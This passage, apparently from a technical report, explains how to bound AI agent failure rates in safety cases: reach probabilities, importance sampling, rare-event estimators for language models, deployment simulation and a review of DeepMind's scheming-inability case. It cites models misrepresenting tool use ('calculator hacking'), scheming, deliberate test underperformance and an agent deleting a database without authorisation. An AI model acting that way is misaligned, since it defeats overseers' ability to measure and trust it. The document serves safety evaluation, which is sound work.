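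A developer who expects the history to have some influence can add an allowance for it. Baheri and Wei prove that if the history changes the distribution of results by a total difference of at most *η*, the bound over *T* actions rises by at most *Tη*/2. This allowance can easily be much larger than the original bound. The largest difference they measured in the file system was 0.08, which was within the range expected by chance, but a real difference of that size would add 40 percentage points to the bound over ten actions. To keep the allowance below one in 100,000 over ten actions, the developer would have to show that the history never changes the probability of any result by more than one in a million.

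## Adding reach probabilities when the worst-case bound is too loose

In the running example, the worst-state bound of 5% is far too high to show that the agent meets its target of ten failures per million episodes. If the developer cannot lower this bound, the remaining option is to find out how often episodes reach the dangerous states. An upper limit on that probability is often enough and is much easier to establish than an exact value.

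### An upper limit on reach

Suppose that at most a share *r*<sub>max</sub> of episodes enter the risky class. Write *c*<sub>risky</sub> for the highest conditional failure rate in that class and *c*<sub>other</sub> for the highest failure rate among all other states. Then

$$\text{average failure rate} \le r_{\max}\,c_{\text{risky}} + c_{\text{other}}.$$

This is the entry-set inequality with the number 1 replaced by a limit on the probability of entry. In the example, episodes outside the class account for 0.1 failures per million, which leaves 9.9 per million for episodes that enter it. Since at most 5% of those episodes fail, the agent meets the target if no more than about one episode in 5,050 enters the class.

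Suppose the developer checks the logs of 100,000 ordinary episodes and finds that ten entered the class. The 95% upper confidence limit on the reach probability is then about 17 in 100,000, and the bound on the average is 8.6 failures per million. If the true reach probability is one in 10,000, the developer has a 79% chance of seeing few enough entries to meet the target. To have a similar chance of meeting it by counting failures, the developer would need about two million episodes, because failures are about 20 times rarer than entries.

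The count has to include every entry. If the software that searches the logs misses half the entries, the true limit on reach is twice as high, and the bound rises to 17 failures per million.

The 5% usually comes from tests too, so both numbers may be wrong. The simplest way to allow for this is to split the permitted 5% chance of error between them, but a developer can get a lower limit if both tests are clean. Suppose none of 10,000 ordinary episodes enters the class, and none of 300 forks from its worst state fails. Multiplying separate limits at 97.5% confidence gives about 4.5 failures per million. The rule that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use for clean milestone tests treats the two results as one record. If the reach probability is *r* and the conditional failure rate is *c*, the probability that both tests come out clean is about *e*<sup>−(10,000*r* + 300*c*)</sup>. That probability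 is at least 5% only if 10,000*r* + 300*c* is at most 3, in which case the product *rc* cannot exceed 0.75 per million. This combined limit is about a sixth of the product of the separate limits, but the rule gives no limit if any episode enters the class or any fork fails.

### Between the average and the worst case

A developer may have several classes of states and several partial facts about how often they occur. The linear program that Watson and colleagues use for their taxiing aircraft combines such facts:

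$$\max_{x}\; x\cdot b \quad\text{subject to}\quad x\cdot a_i\le\theta_i \text{ for each } i,\quad x\ge 0,\quad \sum_s x_s=1.$$

Here *x* lists the share of episodes in each class at the checkpoint, and *b* lists the highest conditional failure rate in each class. Each pair *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> expresses one fact, such as "at most one episode in 5,000 is in the password class". If the facts determine *x* and *b* contains exact rates, the answer is the average failure rate. If there are no facts, the answer is the worst-state bound.

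Suppose the running example has a second risky class, in which the agent has taken over half-finished work from another agent. The agent fails 0.1% of the time in this class, which contains one episode in 1,000.

| What the developer knows | Highest possible average (failures per million) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about reach | 50,000 |
| At most 1 in 5,000 episodes is in the password class | 1,010 |
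| Also, at most 1 in 500 is in either risky class | 11.9 |
| The exact share of episodes in each class | 6.1 |

The limit on the password class still leaves a high bound, because all the other episodes could be in the milder class. A rough limit on both classes together removes most of the excess.

The developer can also use the program to see where better evidence would help. With both limits in place, raising the limit on the password class by 100 episodes per million would raise the maximum by 4.9 failures per million, while raising the limit on the combined total by the same amount would add only 0.1. The developer should therefore focus any further effort on the password class.

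Watson and colleagues also work backwards from a permitted error probability *ε* to the set of distributions that satisfy *x*·*b* ≤ *ε*. If *ε* is ten per million, this is the set of mixes in which 5% of the password share, plus 0.1% of the handover share, plus one ten-millionth of the rest, is at most ten per million. One password episode uses as much of this allowance as 50 handovers.

A developer who takes the constraints from logs should use upper confidence limits, since an estimate that is too low makes the bound too low. The constraints must also hold for whoever selects the state. Logs of ordinary customers don't limit how often an attacker can plant a password, so for a claim about attackers the developer must drop that constraint and accept a higher bound.

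### Weighting chosen states

A tester who forks mostly from dangerous states can still estimate the average failure rate by giving each result a weight. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the tester picks state *s*. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*s*) in the formula for the average gives

$$\sum_s r(s)\,c(s)=\sum_s q(s)\,\frac{r(s)}{q(s)}\,c(s).$$

The right-hand side is the mean result of forks drawn from *q* when each failure counts as *r*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) instead of one. This ratio is the *importance weight*, and the method is *importance sampling*. The estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, as long as the tester has some chance of picking every state through which deployment can fail.

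Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes from the checkpoint in the original example, half from the risky class and half from other states. Risky states are heavily overrepresented relative to how often they occur, so a failure from one of them has a weight of only 0.0002. About 25 of the 500 episodes from risky states fail, which gives an estimate of five failures per million episodes. The tester would need to run nearly five million ordinary episodes to observe as many failures.

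The 500 other forks will almost certainly all succeed, since each fails with a probability of one in 10 million. But about one time in 20,000, one of them would fail. That failure would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate by 2,000 per million. Because of these rare jumps, the true standard error of the estimate is about 14 failures per million, while the standard error calculated from a typical sample is about one. A typical estimate is therefore close to the truth but slightly too low, and the tester can't tell from the sample that the contribution from these rare failures is missing.

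A large weight also raises the upper limit on the average failure rate that a test without failures can establish. If no state has a weight above *w*, each fork fails with a probability of at least the average failure rate divided by *w*, so *n* forks without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3*w*/*n*. Here *w* is 2, so the limit would have been 0.6% if none of the 1,000 forks had failed. If a barrier made failure impossible outside the risky class, the tester could take all 1,000 forks from that class. The weight would then be 0.0001, and a test without failures would give a limit of 0.3 per million.

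### Adversarial tests that give an unbiased average

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed using importance sampling, an old technique, on trained agents, with an adversary choosing where each episode starts. They tested agents that drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and agents that kept a simulated humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's starting pose.

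An adversary needs to know which starts are dangerous, but a good agent fails too rarely to provide examples. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes after only 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. To find a failure, the adversary drew many random starts and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. For the median agent, the adversary needed five episodes to find a crash in the driving task and 33 to find a humanoid fall, while random testing needed about 1,000 and 110,000. Rerunning starts from which the humanoid had fallen during training took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall.

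To estimate the average failure rate, they drew starts from the ordinary distribution and kept each one with a probability that depended on its predicted risk. They then corrected for this selection with importance weights. The best rule follows from the variance of a single weighted result, which is

$$\sum_s \frac{r(s)^2\,c(s)}{q(s)}-(\text{average failure rate})^2.$$

The variance is smallest when *q*(*s*) is proportional to *r*(*s*) times the square root of *c*(*s*). If two states are equally common but one fails 100 times as often as the other, the tester should run that state only ten times as often.

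In the running example, this rule assigns 6.6% of the runs to the risky class. The rest go to ordinary states, where a failure is very unlikely but would count heavily. Compared with ordinary sampling, the rule reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of only 44. If a barrier rules out failures outside the risky class, the factor is about 10,000.

A poor predictor makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, provided the predicted risks stay above some minimum. Uesato and colleagues assume that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. If the final agent has a kind of failure that the weaker versions didn't, the adversary will rarely try the starting states that cause it, and most estimates will be too low even though the method is unbiased.

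These simulators had a known distribution of starting states. For a language-model agent, a transcript written to look dangerous has no known reach probability, so the tester can't weight it. The tester can weight states drawn from logs, because it is known how they were selected. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a million logged episodes. The tester could fork from all 10,000 flagged episodes and from a random 1% of the others, then count each failure among the others 100 times. The total, divided by a million, estimates the average rate for the logged mix of states, even if the classifier is inaccurate.

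### Building up the reach probability in stages

If nobody knows the reach probability and it is too small to measure directly, multilevel splitting estimates it in stages. Let *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L*<sub>*m*</sub> be events that every failing episode passes in order, with *L*<sub>*m*</sub> the entry into the risky class. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\underbrace{\Pr(L_1)\Pr(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots\Pr(L_m\mid L_{m-1})}_{\text{reach probability}}\;\underbrace{\Pr(\text{failure}\mid L_m)}_{\text{conditional failure rate}}.$$

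Suppose an agent reaches the stray password in four stages and passes each stage one time in ten. The stages might be leaving its own folder, opening a settings directory, reading a configuration file and searching it for credentials. The tester runs 1,000 ordinary episodes, starts 1,000 new runs from copies of the 100 or so states that reached the first stage, and repeats this for each later stage. After five rounds, the tester has estimates of four factors of 10% and one of 5%. If all the states at each stage are about equally dangerous, the product of these estimates has a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary testing would need about 3.6 million episodes for the same precision.

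Each round must start from states that the previous round produced, which the milestone tests described earlier did not require. A drawback of copying is that many runs in the later rounds may descend from the same few early ones. If most failures come by a route that looks unpromising at first, a test with few runs may drop every run on that route before the final stage.

### Estimators for language models

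Several papers from 2026 apply these techniques to model-generated text. Most of them hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model produces a rare output by chance, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts concern the worst of many queries.

In Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues sample outputs from a modified copy of the model. They train the copy to produce the rare event more often while staying close to the original, and weight each output by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. In principle, the same weights work for an agent with tools. The tools respond to a given history in the same way whichever model wrote it, so their unknown probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

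Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, chosen because the researchers could work out the true probability by other means. For events with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. The method still reduced computing time by a factor of more than 800 when the time spent training the copy was included.

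The gains were much smaller for events that required several words. With training included, the largest gain was 35-fold when the words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the more common events, counting training turned the gain into a net loss.

The most serious problem is one they call under-coverage. Write *g* for the share of the copy's outputs in which the event occurs. With *N* samples, the squared relative error of the estimate is on average

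$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-g}{g}+\frac{\chi^2}{g}\right],$$

where *χ*<sup>2</sup> measures how far the copy's mix of failures departs from the original's. Training raises *g*, but it can do so by making one kind of failure very common and neglecting another. Suppose a model has two equally likely ways of deleting a database, and the copy learns only one. Nearly every estimate will then be half the true rate, and the weights will look perfectly stable because no sample contains the neglected kind. Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights cannot certify that the copy has covered every route.

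They suggest that training can target a necessary condition for the failure, such as issuing a delete command, even if many outputs that meet it are harmless. Those harmless outputs waste samples, but a condition that leaves out some failures can make the estimate far too low.

Other methods depend more on having seen the failure already. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, cited earlier, uses examples of the harmful output to steer a model's internal activity towards harmful answers. According to Yang and colleagues, its method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for probabilities around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a completion as a path through a sequence of tokens. Its method makes small changes to existing texts and uses a score to move towards the rare event. In Yang and colleagues' comparison,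 this method was accurate for moderately rare events but never produced one with a probability below about one in 100,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that needs no training. The method generates many responses in parallel, each carrying a share of the total probability. At intervals it sorts the unfinished responses into groups, then copies members of groups with few members and drops members of groups with many, while keeping each group's total share the same. If a group holds 0.1% of the probability and ends up with 1,000 members, each carries one millionth of the total. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups.

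The choice of groups greatly affects efficiency, though. In one test, a small story-writing model had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000 of producing a toxic story. Grouping at first by the model's internal activity, and later by a toxicity score, roughly halved the number of samples required. Grouping by the toxicity score alone required 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, probably because the opening words of a story rarely show how it will end. Random groups required more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping, the spread between repeated estimates was larger than the probability being estimated.

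The samples from this approach remain useful if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, the true probability of one became 28.9 in 100,000. Two methods tuned to the old definition estimated it at 11.3 and 12.1 in 100,000, while estimates from the weighted samples ranged from 28.5 to 33.0. Safety cases may well face this problem, since reviewers can ask for a broader definition of harm after testing ends.

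*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies multilevel splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. It estimates the probability that a random input leads a very small model to choose a particular next token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Two older methods, which search for inputs that trigger the token, often found none and returned zero. A third, which recombines parts of the model's activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. The splitting method was less biased, but it badly underestimated some probabilities because its statistical description of the model's normal activity was inaccurate. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

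A safety case needs an upper limit, and none of these estimators automatically provides one. An estimator that tends to err on the high side is safer to use, but its estimate for a particular event may still be too low. None of the main tests involved an agent working with tools, so the reported gains may not carry over to long episodes.

### Forecasting from past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, described at the beginning, needs no weights because it samples representative conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production data they used to check the forecasts. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its releases.

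The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own production conversations again. The model and the conversations were unchanged, so any difference from its original behaviour had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

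Errors of this size matter if a developer uses a simulation to estimate reach probabilities. In the running example, the agent still meets the target if the true reach probability is twice the forecast. If the forecast were one in 10,000 and the true probability were 21 times that, the agent would fail in about 105 episodes per million, more than ten times the target.

Forecasts from simulated conversations were about as accurate overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it was closer in eight.

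The comparison with adversarially selected prompts is the most direct evidence on whether failure rates from chosen states can be read as frequencies. The selected prompts predicted the direction of large changes correctly only 54% of the time, against 92% for the simulation. Because those prompts had made earlier models fail, the results partly measured whether a new model had the same weaknesses. They did not show how often users wrote such prompts.

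This comparison does not test whether failure rates from chosen states hold as upper bounds. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of the selected prompts and in one production reply per 100,000, while its successor misbehaves on 10% of the prompts and in three replies per 100,000. The failure rate on the prompts falls while the production rate rises, but 20% and 10% are both far above the production rates. To test a worst-state bound, researchers would need to look for individual production contexts in which the model fails more often than the bound allows.

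Simulation cannot replace tests from dangerous states, because OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias, which is importance sampling with logged states. A developer can also combine simulation with forks. In the running example, entries into the risky class are common enough to count in a simulation, and forks can measure the failure rate from there.

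For agents, the simulation also has to imitate the tools. The main study regenerated only one reply per conversation, which is too short to show whether an agent would reach a state many steps later. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of live services. When a model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these resources.

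Outside reviewers rarely have access to production logs, but they can use public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data. That may be accurate enough for a reviewer who only needs to know whether a developer's reach estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

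### Precursors at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators can't wait for enough meltdowns to measure an average rate, so they learn from events that brought a plant closer to a meltdown than usual. The US regulator, the NRC, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to assess the risk from all operating plants over a period, not to rate individual plants.

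NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the procedure. Staff screen every event report that plant operators submit and analyse those that might be precursors. If an event such as a loss of outside power disrupted the plant, they calculate a conditional failure rate, which is the probability of core damage given the disruption and any equipment that had failed. Staff cannot rerun a reactor from the moment of the event, so they use a risk model and map the observed failures onto its accident sequences (NRC, 1999).

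The programme also covers periods when equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong. Staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. For disruptions the threshold can be higher, so routine shutdowns don't qualify. The NRC calls an event of either kind "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. A later NRC summary reports 138 precursors in a decade and gives 2002 as the year of the last significant one, which involved several simultaneous faults at the Davis-Besse plant.

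An AI developer could treat a broken safeguard the same way. Suppose the approver that screens deletion requests in the running example is offline for a day while the agent runs 10,000 episodes. The outage adds about five failures per million episodes, so the probability of at least one extra failure that day is about 5%. The developer should record that risk even if no database was lost.

Precursors supply reach data because they are events that actually happened. If a developer logs every entry into the risky class during a million episodes, there will be about 100. Forks show that each had a 5% chance of ending in failure, so the expected number of failures is five, close to the true average of 5.1 per million. The developer doesn't need to observe any failures to make this estimate, but the count must include any entries that ended in failure. If a class fails 60% of the time, near misses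 are only 40% of entries, so counting them alone would make the estimate 60% too low.

The developer must also decide in advance which moment of each episode to assess, such as the first entry into the class. Picking the most dangerous moment afterwards makes the total too high, because the conditional failure rate rises and falls during an episode. The excess has a limit, however. As shown earlier, the share of episodes that ever reach a conditional rate of *a* is at most the average failure rate *µ* divided by *a*. Adding this up over all values of *a* shows that the mean of the highest rates is at most

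$$\mu\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

which is about 13 times the average in the running example. A total calculated in this way is therefore still an upper bound on the average, apart from sampling error, and a much tighter one than the worst-state bound of 5%.

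## Writing and checking the claim in a safety case

A bound on a failure rate holds only under certain conditions, such as a particular set of states, a limit on the number of actions or a known mix of tasks. A safety case has to state these conditions along with the bound. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell which test result would contradict the claim.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) writes the claim in a safety case as a contract: the system meets a stated guarantee whenever its input meets stated assumptions. In the strict version, the guarantee holds for every input that meets the assumptions. Burton doesn't expect anyone to prove this for a realistic system. The weaker version requires the guarantee to hold only for a large enough share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, which limits the average failure rate.

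### What counts as a failure

Established safety practice starts from the harm. Feakins and colleagues use definitions from an international standard: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the running example, the hazard is a production password in a file the agent can read, the hazardous event is the deletion of the database, and the harm is the loss of customers' records.

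Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, here by removing the password from the file. If they can't, they reduce the likelihood or the severity of the harm. The likelihood depends on both the reach probability and the conditional failure rate, so the developer can lower it by making the password harder to find or by requiring approval for deletions. Hourly backups reduce the severity. The agent still deletes the database as often as before, but each deletion destroys at most an hour of records. "Deletes the database" and "destroys more than an hour of records" are therefore different failures with different rates, and the developer must specify which one the claim covers.

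It can be hard to say where a failure begins. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars in damage, and who decides this. A developer can avoid part of this problem by defining failure as an event that software can detect and arguing separately about how much harm that event does.

Some risk always remains, and a designated risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under a British principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the owner can stop only when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Buhl and colleagues note that other industries commonly apply this principle to a middle band of risks, between the unacceptable and the acceptable. A developer whose risk falls in that band may still have to add a cheap safeguard, such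 as backups, after meeting the target of ten failures per million episodes.

### Three claims for the running example

Suppose that the database now refuses every deletion without the password. No failure can then bypass the risky class, and the true average is five failures per million episodes. The developer could try to show that the agent meets the target with any of three claims. The first uses no reach probability:

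> If an agent behind version 4.1 of the permission server has just obtained a production password, the probability that it deletes the database without authorisation is at most one in 100,000, whichever reachable state it is in.

This claim would be false without a new safeguard, because the agent currently fails from these states 5% of the time. The developer might remove the account's right to delete, so that a deletion can happen only if the permission server wrongly grants a request. The evidence would be code showing that the server's decision doesn't depend on anything the agent writes, and tests showing that the server wrongly grants at most one request in 100,000.

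A single bad state makes the claim false. If the claim is true, 1,000 forks from one state have at most a 1% chance of producing any deletion, so even one deletion is strong evidence against it. But a reviewer who runs 1,000 forks from each of 100 states has up to a 63% chance of seeing a deletion even if the claim is true. The reviewer should therefore run fresh forks from the state where the deletion occurred before rejecting the claim.

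The second claim multiplies a reach bound by a conditional bound:

> At most 122 episodes in a million obtain a production password, and at most 6.05% of those end in an unauthorised deletion, so at most 7.4 episodes in a million end that way.

Here the developer searched the logs of a million recent episodes and found 100 in which the model obtained the password. Of 2,000 forks spread evenly over those 100 episodes, 100 ended in a deletion. The two figures in the claim are the upper limits at 97.5% confidence.

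The second limit treats the forks as independent, which is reasonable only if the 100 entries are about equally dangerous. If all the failures came from five entries that failed every time, the evidence would amount to five failures in 100 entries. The conditional limit would then be about 11%, and the product would be nearly 14 per million, which misses the target.

The third claim concerns the average directly:

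> At most ten in a million of the episodes that customers start between July and September end in an unauthorised deletion.

The evidence is a count of failures in representative episodes. The developer would need about two million episodes to have a good chance of supporting the claim. After release, 16 or more deletions in a million episodes would contradict the claim, because that many would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true.

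| What the claim must state | Worst-state claim | Reach and conditional claim | Average-rate claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of states | Every state in which the agent has just obtained the password, from any source | The same set, with a log search that finds every entry | No set of states, but a stated mix of tasks |
| Horizon | To the end of the episode | The same, with forks that run as long as real episodes | Whole episodes |
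| Number of attempts | One deletion request per episode | As many requests as the product allows, in forks and in deployment | As many requests as the product allows |
| Version | The permission server and its settings, with any model | The model, tools and instructions, identical in logs, forks and product | The model, tools and instructions |
| Confidence level | 95% for the server's error rate | 97.5% for each bound | 95% |
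| Finding that defeats it | One state with a rate above 1 in 100,000 | More than 140 entries in a new sample of a million episodes, or a conditional rate above 6.05% | 16 or more deletions in a million episodes, or a different mix of tasks |

More than 140 entries would contradict the reach bound. The agent could still meet the overall target, because the product stays below ten per million as long as the reach probability is below about 165 per million.

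All three claims concern a single episode, so a claim about a month or a year must also state how many episodes it covers.

### Combining confidence levels

Either bound in the second claim could be wrong. The method behind each one gives too low a limit at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is too low cannot exceed the sum of the two:

$$\Pr(\text{both bounds hold}) \ge 1-0.025-0.025=0.95.$$

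This holds even if the errors are related, for example because both bounds use the same logs. If the errors were independent, the confidence would rise only to 95.06%. If the developer used two limits at 95% confidence, the product would be guaranteed only 90% confidence.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter method for building safety cases, extends this rule to a whole argument. The doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its subclaims, though this sum is often a very cautious estimate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the rule to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Each of that part's seven components needed 99.3% confidence for the seven together to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, particularly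 when it depends on judgements about the future.

If the developer can test a component by counting, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.3% takes only about 65% more clean runs. But no number of runs can show that the set of states is complete. Suppose a reviewer accepts the 5% statistical doubt in the second claim, but also sees a 10% chance that the log search misses some kind of entry and a 5% chance that the forks are unfaithful. The total doubt is then up to 20%, and unlimited forks would remove only 2.5 percentage points of it.

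Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the claim. They give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of a sunny day are right 95% of the time. That figure describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how sunny the day will be.

The risk depends on both the claimed failure rate and the reviewer's confidence in it. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the agent fails at most ten times per million episodes, but thinks the rate could be 1,000 per million if the claim is wrong. The overall failure rate could then be almost 60 per million, with 50 of those failures coming from the 5% doubt. Lowering the claimed rate from ten per million to one, with the same confidence, would reduce the overall rate only to about 51.

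### The external review of Google DeepMind's claim

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with limited contact with DeepMind.

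DeepMind's argument works much like an entry set. DeepMind claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation. It then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers looked for severe harm that bypasses these conditions, and found examples in ordinary accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change to an important system.

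The reviewers also found that the main claim was broader than the argument for it. According to DeepMind's diagram, "AI model X" would be unable to do severe harm in "deployment Y", whether or not it was misaligned. Read literally, this could also cover misuse and mistakes that involve no scheming, but the text repeatedly limits the argument to harm through scheming. The abstract also uses the more cautious phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers thought DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

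Several terms in the claim had no clear meaning. DeepMind gave no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its tools, memory and monitors. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successor models within four months, but named no measurable condition under which it would stop holding sooner. The argument also depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was presumably trying to improve because they make a model more useful.

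Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not show the tested behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in deployment. A model might deliberately underperform on a test, or do better with other tools, so its score on a test sets only a lower limit on its ability.

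The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had published it only as research. They applied the standard for a release decision, praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. A research template can reasonably leave X and Y blank, but before a release the developer has to fill them in, and then either narrow the claim to harm through scheming or add arguments about the other routes to harm.

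### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can check a numerical claim by asking the following questions in order. The first few can reveal problems that make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What is the rate a share of? The symptom of a bad answer is a conditional rate reported as a frequency, such as "the agent deletes the database 5% of the time". The developer should be able to restate the rate per million customer episodes, or admit that it applies only to forks from chosen states.

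2. Who chose the set of states, and when? It is a bad sign if the final set is smaller than the planned one and the missing states are those from which the agent failed. The reviewer should ask for the dated original definition and for all results, including any that the developer discarded.

3. What happened after a failure? A developer may fix the fault and restart the count from zero, as if the failure had never happened. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, which Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. It keeps the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, showing a rate of one in 100,000 then takes about 474,000 runs in total. After a failure on run 50,000, the developer would need 424,000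 more clean runs, compared with 300,000 after a restart. But if the failure comes after about run 174,000, restarting requires more runs, so a strict reviewer would ask for whichever number is larger.

4. What covers the states that nobody tested? The developer may present a search that found nothing as a bound, for example by citing 10,000 adversarial runs that found no state with a failure rate above 5%. That result describes the search. A bound also needs a complete list of states, a safeguard that works in all of them, or a calculation that covers every permitted action.

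5. Does the reach probability describe current use? The symptom is a log that ends before a change in the product. Suppose the logs end in May, and in June the company lets agents read one another's notes, so that one episode in 1,000 now obtains the password. The average rises to about 50 failures per million, while the safety case still claims at most 7.4. Buhl and colleagues recommend listing in advance which changes require an updated safety case, and tracking key figures after release. For this claim, the most useful figure to track is the number of password entries per million episodes.

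6. Do the tests match the product? In a bad answer, the forks use another version of the model, stop after fewer actions, or allow fewer deletion requests than customers' episodes do.

7. Do the confidence levels add up? A common error is to multiply two limits at 95% confidence and report the product at 95%.

8. What would make the developer withdraw the claim? The developer has no good answer if every failure would count as unrealistic and every clean run as support. Barrett and colleagues, the reviewers of DeepMind's case, want developers to specify which evidence would overturn the conclusion and which changes to the model or its use would invalidate it.

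### The dispute over numerical claims

Some reviewers treat the absence of numbers as a fault. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies for managing severe risks. One company's policy scored 10% on whether it stated the risk it would tolerate at least partly in numbers, and only because it mentioned an intention to quantify risks. It scored zero on whether it gave a numerical probability and severity for every risk. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, accept qualitative objectives in early safety cases, along with substitutes such as limits on a model's capabilities, but think later cases should measure risk more directly.

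The sceptics doubt that anyone can justify such numbers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that regulators in established fields generally know which harms to look for and can count them, as when laboratory tests identify liver damage from a drug and researchers combine the cases. But nobody has yet imagined some of the harms that advanced AI might cause, so nobody can assign them probabilities. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI, and they accept qualitative arguments as a legitimate way to assess risk. Burton points out that even for self-driving cars, nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

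The reviewers of DeepMind's case agree with parts of both positions. They ask developers for a maximum tolerable probability of harm and a required confidence level for each test. But they argue that behavioural tests alone cannot show the failure probabilities of around one in a billion that safety-critical systems typically require. They declined to publish numerical scores for DeepMind's evidence because the scores would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. These views are compatible, because a developer who sets a target that testing cannot reach can still learn from it that the safety case needs other evidence, such as limits on what the agent's account can do.

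In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt objects to making safety cases the main focus of transparency, whether or not they include numbers. Greenblatt says that writing one encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe, while their company would very likely carry on even if they failed to make a good case. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report, which collects the evidence on both sides and need not make a specific claim about the level of risk. Greenblatt also considers the objection that a risk report asks too little of developers, because a lack of evidence of danger could look like permission to proceed. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones. One suggested compromise is to include a safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

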